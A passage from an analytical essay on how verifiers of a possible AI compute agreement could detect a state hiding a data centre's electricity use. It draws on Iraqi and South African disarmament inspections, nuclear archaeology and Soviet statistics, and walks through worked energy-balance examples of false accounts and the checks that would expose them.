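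The inspectors left in December 1998, and a new UN body, UNMOVIC, resumed the work in November 2002. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) describes about 100 open questions, sorted into 29 groups. For each group it sets out what Iraq could do to settle the matter, partly so that nobody could keep adding new demands. It also distinguishes the few cases where the evidence contradicted Iraq's account from the others, where Iraq had not provided convincing evidence.

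Many governments and commentators paid less attention to that distinction. In his January 2003 State of the Union address, President George W. Bush listed quantities of anthrax, nerve agent and other weapons that Iraq had not accounted for, as part of his case that it was still armed. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq that March.

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, found a small number of old chemical shells, but no stockpiles and no sign that production had resumed. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had apparently destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. The team judged that Saddam Hussein hoped to restart some programmes once sanctions ended, and that he had wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons. It also learned that Iraq had given a false account of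 some anthrax that no longer existed. Iraqi scientists had poured it onto the ground near one of Saddam's palaces in 1991, and had kept this from UN inspectors because they feared his anger.

Conetta (2003), in *Disarming Iraq*, had already questioned the reasoning a month after the invasion began. He called it a "fragile assumption" that Iraq could have produced complete and consistent records after a decade of war if it had wanted to. He noted that the US Defense Department had about $1 trillion of untraceable bookkeeping entries at the end of 2002 and had lost track of 1.2 million protective suits. Iraq said that about 6,000 bombs appeared to be missing only because the document that inspectors had found left out three airbases. Conetta added that more than 2,000 inspections since 1991 had found no large hidden stores, which should have counted as evidence against their existence.

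The probability calculation helps explain why similar reasoning worked in 1995 but misled people in 2003. If hospitals had really needed the growth media, a purchase like Iraq's would have been extremely unlikely, so the mismatch was strong evidence. After 1991, a gap was likely whether Iraq had hidden its weapons or had destroyed them without keeping proper records. If the chance of a gap was, say, 95% with hidden weapons and 90% with poorly recorded destruction, finding one should have multiplied the odds of hidden weapons by only about 1.06.

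The open questions were not independent either. The secret destruction in 1991 had left gaps in the missile, chemical and biological accounts at once, so a hundred open questions amounted to far fewer than a hundred separate warnings. An electricity verifier could make the same mistake of counting related gaps separately if a country's statistics office had lost its archives in a war. The country's fuel, sales and equipment records might all fail to balance without any of the mismatches being evidence of a data centre.

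A verifier should therefore report unexplained gaps separately from explanations that other evidence has contradicted. An unexplained gap is a reason to keep monitoring or ask for access. A contradicted explanation is much stronger evidence that someone is lying, though the lie may concern something other than a hidden site.

### South Africa's operating records

In South Africa, inspectors resolved an apparent discrepancy because the government gave them access and the old records had survived. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons. It dismantled them, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material that October, without mentioning the weapons. To check that the list was complete, the IAEA had to work out how much enriched uranium the country had ever made.

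The rules required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many of its plants' records went back to the mid-1970s. According to IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), they included accounts of material entering and leaving, notes on which parts of the pilot enrichment plant were running, and its electricity consumption from 1980 on. The inspectors found these records consistent with each other and with the amount of enriched uranium South Africa said it had produced.

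They then calculated a balance for uranium-235. The amount entering the plant as natural uranium should have equalled the amount leaving in enriched uranium, depleted uranium (the leftover material) and losses, but it did not. The IAEA called this an "apparent discrepancy" and suggested that the cause was poor measurement of the depleted uranium, which the plant's managers had considered almost worthless.

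According to Stumpf (1995), who headed South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, the plant had filled more than 270 cylinders with depleted uranium, which together contained far more uranium-235 than the weapon-grade product did. Nobody had mixed the contents to make them uniform or analysed them precisely. A modest percentage error in measuring the depleted uranium could therefore have hidden enough uranium-235 for several bombs.

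Team members made four more visits. They reviewed particular periods when the plant was running or shut down, examined many thousands of records, and studied technical reports on chemical losses specific to the plant's process. This work substantially reduced the discrepancy, and IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) judged it reasonable to conclude that the balance was consistent. The team also estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, given when and how it had run, and the result agreed with South Africa's declaration. A similar discrepancy at a second plant, designed to make only low-enriched reactor fuel, was still unresolved because the IAEA had given it lower priority.

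The inspectors also checked that the records were genuine. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews by an American national laboratory, they recall taking paper and ink samples to the FBI and to forensic agencies in other countries, all of which dated them correctly. One inspector, who helped reconstruct 15 years of operations with hand calculators, never doubted the records because he came to recognise the individual operators' habits. He did not think anyone could fake those habits, though the work of forging such records would depend on how many a state had to produce.

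Even so, the inspectors could not tell from a complete list of material what the material had been for. In 1992 they visited a site in the Kalahari desert and saw a corrugated metal building with a concrete floor, which their hosts described as an air force store and workshop. They found no evidence of nuclear testing. Stumpf later wrote that South Africa had dug two shafts at the site for a nuclear test and built a corrugated iron shed over one. The inspectors' finding was correct, because South Africa had never carried out a test, but they had missed the purpose of the site.

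IAEA inspectors suspected that South Africa had had a nuclear weapons programme soon after their first visits in 1991, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. The head of the team recalls in the PNNL interviews that the country had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor could have needed. President F. W. de Klerk announced the former weapons programme in March 1993, before the IAEA had to raise the matter publicly.

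The IAEA was able to reconstruct the plant's history partly by luck, since South Africa could legally have destroyed two-thirds of the records. An AI agreement could require utilities, fuel suppliers and large electricity users to keep their original meter readings and invoices for as long as the agreement lasts. The inspectors in South Africa resolved the discrepancy by going back to particular periods when the plant had started, stopped or changed its output, so annual totals would not be enough.

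## What it costs a state to keep false accounts consistent

The inspectors in South Africa were reading genuine records. A government that expects outsiders to compare its records can write false ones that agree with each other, so that comparing them reveals no discrepancy. The effort this takes depends mainly on how many of the relevant records are independent, and much less on how many there are in total.

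### Five records and one secret load

The imaginary country with the secret 500 MW data centre shows why. Suppose a verifier has five of its annual records: gas imports (after allowing for storage), gas used by fertiliser factories, fertiliser output, electricity generated, and electricity used by aluminium smelters. To keep the example small, suppose the verifier knows the rest of the accounts and they are true. Dams generate 40 TWh, other factories and homes burn 2.00 million tonnes of gas, and other electricity users and losses take 90 TWh. Three balance identities then connect the five records, with gas and fertiliser in millions of tonnes and electricity in TWh:

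- gas imports = gas for fertiliser + 2.00 + 0.144 × (generation − 40)
- fertiliser output = 2.4 × gas for fertiliser
- generation = smelters' electricity + 90

The country really generated 104.4 TWh, and its smelters used 10 TWh. If the state leaves out the data centre and changes nothing else, the last identity fails by 4.4 TWh. The table shows three false versions of the accounts in which every identity holds and the residual is zero. Hiding imports and inventing fertiliser are both forms of omission.

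| Record | True figure | Relabelling as smelting | Hiding gas imports | Inventing fertiliser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas imports | 13.27 | 13.27 | 12.64 | 13.27 |
| Gas for fertiliser | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.63 |
| Fertiliser output | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| Generation | 104.4 | 104.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Smelters' electricity | 10.0 | 14.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Figures altered | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |

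Relabelling the hidden load as smelter use is the easiest lie to keep consistent, because the state changes only one figure. If a foreign company owns the smelters and publishes their electricity use, the state can no longer inflate that figure, so it has to leave 4.4 TWh out of generation and explain the gas that produced it. The easiest way is to hide the gas imports, which means changing two figures in all. If the verifier also gets customs records from the countries that sold the gas, the state has to report fertiliser it never made and change three figures. If the country also exports all its fertiliser and the buyers' customs offices record how much arrived, the state has no consistent lie left, because the import and fertiliser records show that the power stations burned enough gas to generate 104.4 TWh, while the known users account for only 100 TWh.

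With five figures and three equations, the state can choose two figures freely and calculate the rest. Each of these outside records removes one of those choices. Two records leave only one false version that fits, and the third rules it out.

More records written by the state would not reduce the number of figures it can choose freely. For example, an emissions inventory calculated from the state's fuel figures adds one figure and one equation, so the state still has two free choices. A hundred extra records of this kind would give the state more figures to falsify, but it could still keep them consistent.

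The independent records also have to cover the right things. If outsiders knew the smelters' electricity use, the fertiliser output and the gas that went into the fertiliser, they would have three independent records, but the last two would measure much the same thing, and the state could still hide gas imports. The example also makes detection easier by assuming that the verifier knows how much electricity everyone else used. If the state can attribute the 4.4 TWh to households, it needs to change only one figure, and none of the three outside records would reveal it.

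Splitting the hidden load among several methods of concealment makes each discrepancy smaller. It does not help much against a verifier who combines all the outside figures into a single balance, because the total gap is still 4.4 TWh however the state splits the load.

*Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009) describes how the IAEA estimated the plutonium building up inside ordinary power reactors. Inspectors checked the serial numbers on the fuel and used seals and cameras to make sure nobody moved it. But they calculated the plutonium from the operator's declared power history, which they could check only for internal consistency. Independent power monitors were available but costly, intrusive and hard to maintain.

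### The kinds of cost

The burden of keeping false accounts consistent depends on how many figures the state alters and on whether it falsifies records at their source or changes only the national totals.

A central office can hide the gas imports with two changes to the totals. The country receives about 190 shiploads of gas a year, at 70,000 tonnes each. To hide the imports at the source, the state would have to erase the port log, customs form and payment record for nine of those shiploads every year. Editing the totals avoids this work, as long as nobody outside asks for a list of the shiploads.

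It also reduces the number of people who must know. A few officials can change a total, whereas erasing shiploads involves port staff, bankers and the managers of the gas terminal. If each person has the same small chance p of revealing the secret in a given year, and they act independently, then:

- chance that nobody talks = (1 − p) raised to the power (people × years)

If each person who knows a secret has a 0.5% chance of revealing it each year, a secret shared by 20 people has a 39% chance of coming out within five years. With 200 people, the chance is over 99%. The calculation assumes that people act independently, which real people do not, and fear can keep thousands of them quiet. It is therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

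Even a central office has to make each new year's figures agree with the false ones already published. If the state reports a data centre's electricity use as that of smelters, the smelters must appear to grow when the data centre doubles in size, and the state has to invent a reason for their decline if the data centre closes.

The state also needs true figures for its own planning. If it falsifies returns at the source, its ministries may order alumina for smelting that never happens. If it changes only the published totals, the ministries can go on using the true figures, but someone could leak or steal them. The state can hardly avoid keeping true figures for a site connected to the grid, because grid controllers must match generation to actual use from second to second, so their control-room data have to include the hidden load.

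Finally, the state risks having a true record come to light. If a defector brings out the real figure for gas imports, the verifier learns that the published figure is false and can estimate the hidden load from the missing 0.63 million tonnes. The state then has to revise other figures in public or find a new explanation, as Iraq did with its "recreated" warehouse documents. The risk is greater if the state edited only the totals, because anyone who obtains the original returns can add them up and prove the fraud.

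### Inventing a plant's history

Nuclear specialists have long considered how a state might forge consistent records, because a country that gives up its weapons could keep a few and rewrite its production history to match. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, proposed comparing a plant's operating records with records of mining, fuel purchases, electricity and other activities, but warned that all of them could be false. He wrote that inventing a consistent operating history was "not easy", but that a group that knew the plant very well could do it. The risk was greatest for recent records, because operators could change computer files without leaving a trace.

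One of Fetter's examples is very close to relabelling. An enrichment plant that made weapon-grade uranium could claim to have made an amount of reactor fuel that would have needed the same raw uranium and enrichment work. Making either 5.5 kg of weapon-grade uranium or 220 kg of reactor fuel could leave the same 1,000 kg of leftover uranium. Fetter therefore wanted physical evidence. The leftovers contain traces of uranium-234, and its ratio to uranium-235 differs by 10–12% between the two cases. However, the amount of uranium-234 in natural ore can vary by more than 10%, which weakens the test.

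*Applications and Limitations of Nuclear Archaeology in Uranium Enrichment Plants* (Sharp, 2013) covers what an operator would have to do to falsify a plant's records. Sharp describes a plant by nine quantities (the amount of uranium in the feed, product and waste, and the share of two isotopes in each), connected by five equations. An inspector therefore needs four more pieces of information to calculate the rest. Sharp considers several cover stories for a hypothetical small plant, like South Africa's, whose operator wants to hide one year's output of about 55 kg of weapon-grade uranium.

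| Cover story | What the operator has to falsify or hide | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The plant was idle that year | 30 tonnes of waste, 30 tonnes of feed, records of electricity and feed preparation | A year's gap in the dated waste, interviews with staff |
| It made reactor fuel | The waste, and about half of the feed figure | Several tonnes of fuel that do not exist |
| It made fuel for a research reactor | Very little, if inspectors cannot find out what the feed contained | About 100 kg of missing fuel, more than the reactor probably ever received |
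| It made slightly less every year | A seventh of each year's waste and product | Unexplained spare capacity, half-empty waste tanks |

Spreading the theft over the plant's lifetime is perhaps the hardest way to steal to detect. If inspectors knew the plant's capacity to within 10%, the operator could hide only about 5 kg a year this way. But Sharp thinks inspectors probably can't establish the capacity that precisely from data that nobody could have falsified. He also notes that small thefts would be easier to hide in a much larger programme.

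Fetter stresses that a forger could succeed. Sharp also concludes that concealment is possible, but stresses how much work it would take. Most of the difficulty in his examples comes from the waste, which inspectors can weigh, analyse and date. Without it, the operator would mainly have to change paperwork and make sure the staff told the same story. Electricity leaves no such waste where it is used. The nearest equivalents are foreign customs records and old satellite images, and a verifier has to make sure somebody is keeping them.

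More recently, Reistad, Glaser and colleagues (2022), in *Document-Based Nuclear Archaeology*, checked for consistency within the archive of JEEP II, a small Norwegian research reactor that ran from 1966 to 2018. For one week in 2010, they compared readings of how much the cooling water warmed up, recorded on paper rolls, with radiation measurements stored digitally. On 6 February both showed the same six shutdowns. A forger would have had to change both records hour by hour, and the handwritten logbook as well. Reistad and colleagues consider such evidence difficult to fake, but they studied only honest records.

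They also point out that a dishonest state could more easily claim that the records no longer exist. The claim would often be believable. According to a label on their shelf, JEEP II's paper rolls were to be discarded after five years, and only about 75 remain. *Reconstructing nuclear histories* (Kretzschmar and Göttsche, 2023), on a former German research centre in Karlsruhe, likewise lists gaps in the archive among the problems this kind of work has to solve. The follow-up, Göttsche's *Reconstructing nuclear histories with archives* (2024), compares the operating history with radioactivity that workers measured while dismantling the site.

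### Tests that caught a false history

In the best real example, North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel only once, in 1990, and showed inspectors the product. As Göttsche (2024) recounts in *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*, the isotope plutonium-240 made up 2.4% of the plutonium in the product but only about 2.25% of that in the waste. If the waste had come from making that product, the two figures should have matched. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated kilograms more than it had declared, though the agency could not work out the full history.

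Göttsche also reports a simulated test in which a state declares a production run from ten years ago but hides one from thirty years ago, with the waste from both in one tank. By comparing five isotopes, the researchers recovered the dates of both runs and how long the fuel had been in the reactor. Using the true part of the state's declaration made the estimates for the hidden run 30–50% more precise, so a state's accurate records can help expose a false declaration.

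*Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis* (Jung, Bosse and Göttsche, 2025) simulated the waste from five or six loads of fuel from North Korea's reactor. When the paper's program received false ranges for how much energy the fuel had produced, its estimates clustered at the edge of the range nearest the true value. The method also correctly distinguished five loads from six, but it could not recover the dates, and it added little when the declared ranges were already narrow and correct.

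In all three cases the inspectors had waste that the state had not altered. The simulations also tested histories that were simply wrong, not ones a skilled forger had designed to pass the test. They are good evidence that one independent record can expose a false declaration, but they provide little evidence of how well consistency checks work on paperwork alone.

### Did Soviet statisticians keep two sets of books?

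Western economists faced a similar problem with the whole Soviet economy, where the state alone collected and published statistics. Grossman (1960) notes in *Some Characteristics of the Statistical System* that Soviet textbooks presented this as an advantage over capitalism. Foreigners wondered whether the government kept a true set of figures for itself and published a false one.

Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman (1962) report in *The Data* that most Western specialists thought the Soviet government did not keep a separate, secret set of figures for its own use. The most direct evidence was an economic plan for 1941, marked "not for publication", which the German army captured and American forces later took from the Germans. Its targets did not differ significantly from the ones the government had announced. An émigré economist who had seen population figures from Ukrainian provinces also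 found them faithfully copied into an internal compilation, even though they showed heavy losses after the state took over the farms. He thought falsifying them in the provincial offices would have been too unwieldy, because too many people would have known.

Neither piece of evidence is conclusive. The plan contained targets, so it could not show whether the government reported its results honestly. The government also had other ways to influence population figures. The leadership purged the statisticians after the 1937 census produced numbers it disliked.

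Lower down, Soviet workers and managers earned more if they reported higher output, so many of them exaggerated. Until 1957 factories reported to both the statistical office and their ministries, and officials could compare the totals in five places. Nutter and colleagues doubt that this achieved much, because the staff had far too many figures to audit. They suggest that close contact between the agencies may have helped officials to misreport together. The economist Mark Harrison, who worked in the Soviet archives decades later, found that accounting fraud commonly involved a conspiracy. Extra checks within one government can therefore force a liar to find accomplices, but this is not much of an obstacle if the accomplices also benefit.

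The Soviet leadership hid information from foreigners mostly by not publishing it. Between 1938 and 1956 it published almost no absolute figures for industrial output. One omission became famous because of a speech in February 1941 by Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of the planning agency, who gave two figures for the country's total wages. Multiplying the number of workers by their average pay gave 123.7 billion roubles, but he also mentioned a total of 161.0 billion. In 1947 the American economist Abram Bergson pointed out the difference and suggested that the published employment figures might leave out munitions workers and prisoners.

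The archives later showed that he was partly right. *Closing the “Bergson Gap”* (Davies 2001) describes a top-secret memorandum from August 1940 that tried to explain a related gap of 8.5 million workers between the census and the employment figures. The memorandum estimated that 1.7 million were soldiers and 2.5 million were prisoners and camp staff. These groups, along with police and party officials, were left out for secrecy and made up 59% of the missing people on its list. The rest, such as domestic servants and people changing jobs, were missing for ordinary statistical reasons. Only two copies of the memorandum existed, and someone wrote in the figures by hand, presumably so that the typist would not see them.

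The published total included munitions workers. The state told regional offices not to report on the defence and precious-metals industries, and the central office added these workers to the national figure itself. In May 1940 the defence and non-ferrous metals ministries employed 2.1 million of the 29 million workers on record. Anyone who had obtained the regional returns and added them up would have found that they fell well short of the national total.

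Even with complete control over its statistics, the government did not, as far as anyone has shown, keep a full second set of books. Instead it left figures out, which took less work and needed very few people in a central office. But the omissions left a mismatch that a foreigner could see, and they confused the government's own planners, who had to estimate the number of prisoners and still could not account for about 630,000 workers. It also took around fifty years to confirm what the gap contained. An AI agreement could at least require states to publish complete energy balances, so that they could not simply leave figures out.

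### Making the lie more expensive

*Complex Questionnaires* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2014), a paper in economic theory, models an official who must decide whether to grant a request and cannot check any of the applicant's answers. In its example, the official wants scholars who are interested in at least two of three fields: law, economics and history. If the official asks about each field directly, a liar who knows a little about past successful answers will notice that every successful applicant who said no to one field said yes to the other two, and can always get the request granted by following that rule.

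The official can instead ask whether the scholar knows three particular books, each of which combines two of the fields. An honest scholar with two interests will know exactly one of the books, and one with all three will know them all. No single answer now determines another, so a liar who looks only for links between pairs of answers has to guess, and succeeds half the time. A better questionnaire reduces this to a third, and if there are many acceptable kinds of applicant, the liar's chances can fall almost to zero. But a liar who can see how two answers together determine a third still succeeds every time with the three books. No questionnaire can stop someone who knows exactly which answers the official will accept.

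A national statistics office knows the balance identities as well as the verifier does, so if it is falsifying figures, it can soon make any further figures linked by those identities agree. It may not know which foreign records the verifier holds, however, and the verifier should keep that secret. The verifier should request all the figures by a deadline and reveal the tests only after they arrive. If the state learns beforehand that the verifier has customs data on gas but none on fertiliser, it could report false fertiliser production to account for gas burned to supply the hidden load.

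If the verifier keeps its tests secret, the state may suspect that it chose them after searching the data for the most suspicious gap. The verifier can avoid this with a method Reistad and colleagues used to protect the Norwegian records. They calculated a hash of a data file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. Before the state hands over its figures, the verifier could publish a hash of a document listing its tests and alarm thresholds. It could release the document after receiving the figures, so that anyone could confirm that the tests had not changed.

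Some governments will not want to publish the electricity use of every factory, but they could publish hashes of the factory files each month and keep the files themselves private. If the verifier later asked to see a few files, the state could not rewrite them first, because they would no longer match their hashes. A hash doesn't show that a file was true to begin with, but a dishonest state would have to prepare a complete set of false files every month, before it knew which ones the verifier would ask for.

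Keeping old editions takes little effort and has exposed inconsistencies before. A 1944 Soviet statistical dictionary included soldiers and people who were "not freely hired" in the "complete wage bill". The 1948 edition left this out, but by 1951 a Western researcher had found it in the earlier one and used it to help explain Bergson's gap. Nutter and colleagues describe another slip. As late as 1957, a Soviet reference book put the country's 1913 industrial output at 6.8% of the American level, which was wrong but fitted the official growth figures. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave figures of 12.5% for 1913 and 50% for 1958. These implied that Soviet output had grown 18-fold, not 36-fold as in the official index.

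Data on individual plants make false accounts hardest to keep consistent, because the state can no longer change only the totals. The plant figures have to add up to those totals, and each false entry describes a real place that has managers and neighbours and can be seen from above. A verifier does not have to examine every plant equally closely. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), nuclear inspectors make quick, rough measurements of many containers to catch large thefts from a few of them. They measure a random sample more carefully to catch small thefts spread over many containers.

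The same combination would work for relabelled electricity. Suppose the imaginary country has 200 large factories. If the state credits the data centre's 4.4 TWh to four of them, each gets an extra 1.1 TWh, which a rough comparison with output should reveal. If it spreads the load over 40 factories, each gets only 0.11 TWh and may pass the rough test. But careful audits of ten factories chosen at random would have about a 90% chance of including at least one with a false return. This assumes that the auditors can enter the factories and will recognise a false return.

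Plant-level data can also miss a data centre that has a private power station. The state can leave both off the list without falsifying the returns from any listed plant, so the verifier needs independent evidence of the power station or its fuel.

### States that import and states that do not

The imaginary country is easy to check because it buys all its gas abroad, which makes it impossible to keep false accounts consistent. If it had its own gas fields instead, the state would write the record of gas supply itself. The verifier would still have independent records of the smelters' electricity and the exported fertiliser, but the state could make its false accounts balance by changing two totals, under-reporting gas production by 0.63 million tonnes and generation by 4.4 TWh.

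A self-sufficient state has more mines, pipelines and railways than a country that only unloads ships, so falsifying records at the source would involve more people. The state avoids involving most of them as long as its central office can edit the totals. Plant-level data and access to sites are therefore more useful in such a country, while for an importer the verifier should begin with the sellers' records. The Soviet Union was close to self-sufficient, which is partly why foreign economists had to rely on contradictions in its own publications.

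Besides buying from a friendly seller, a state could get around foreign records by stockpiling turbines, transformers and chips before an agreement starts. Gas is harder to stockpile, since a 500 MW site needs 0.63 million tonnes of it every year.

If the state relabels the load as household use, the chance of detection depends more on the country's size than on its trade. If households in the imaginary country use 30 TWh a year, another 4.4 TWh would raise their apparent use by about 15%, and a verifier could ask why they suddenly use so much more than similar households nearby. In China, even a 1 GW site would add too little to household use to stand out.
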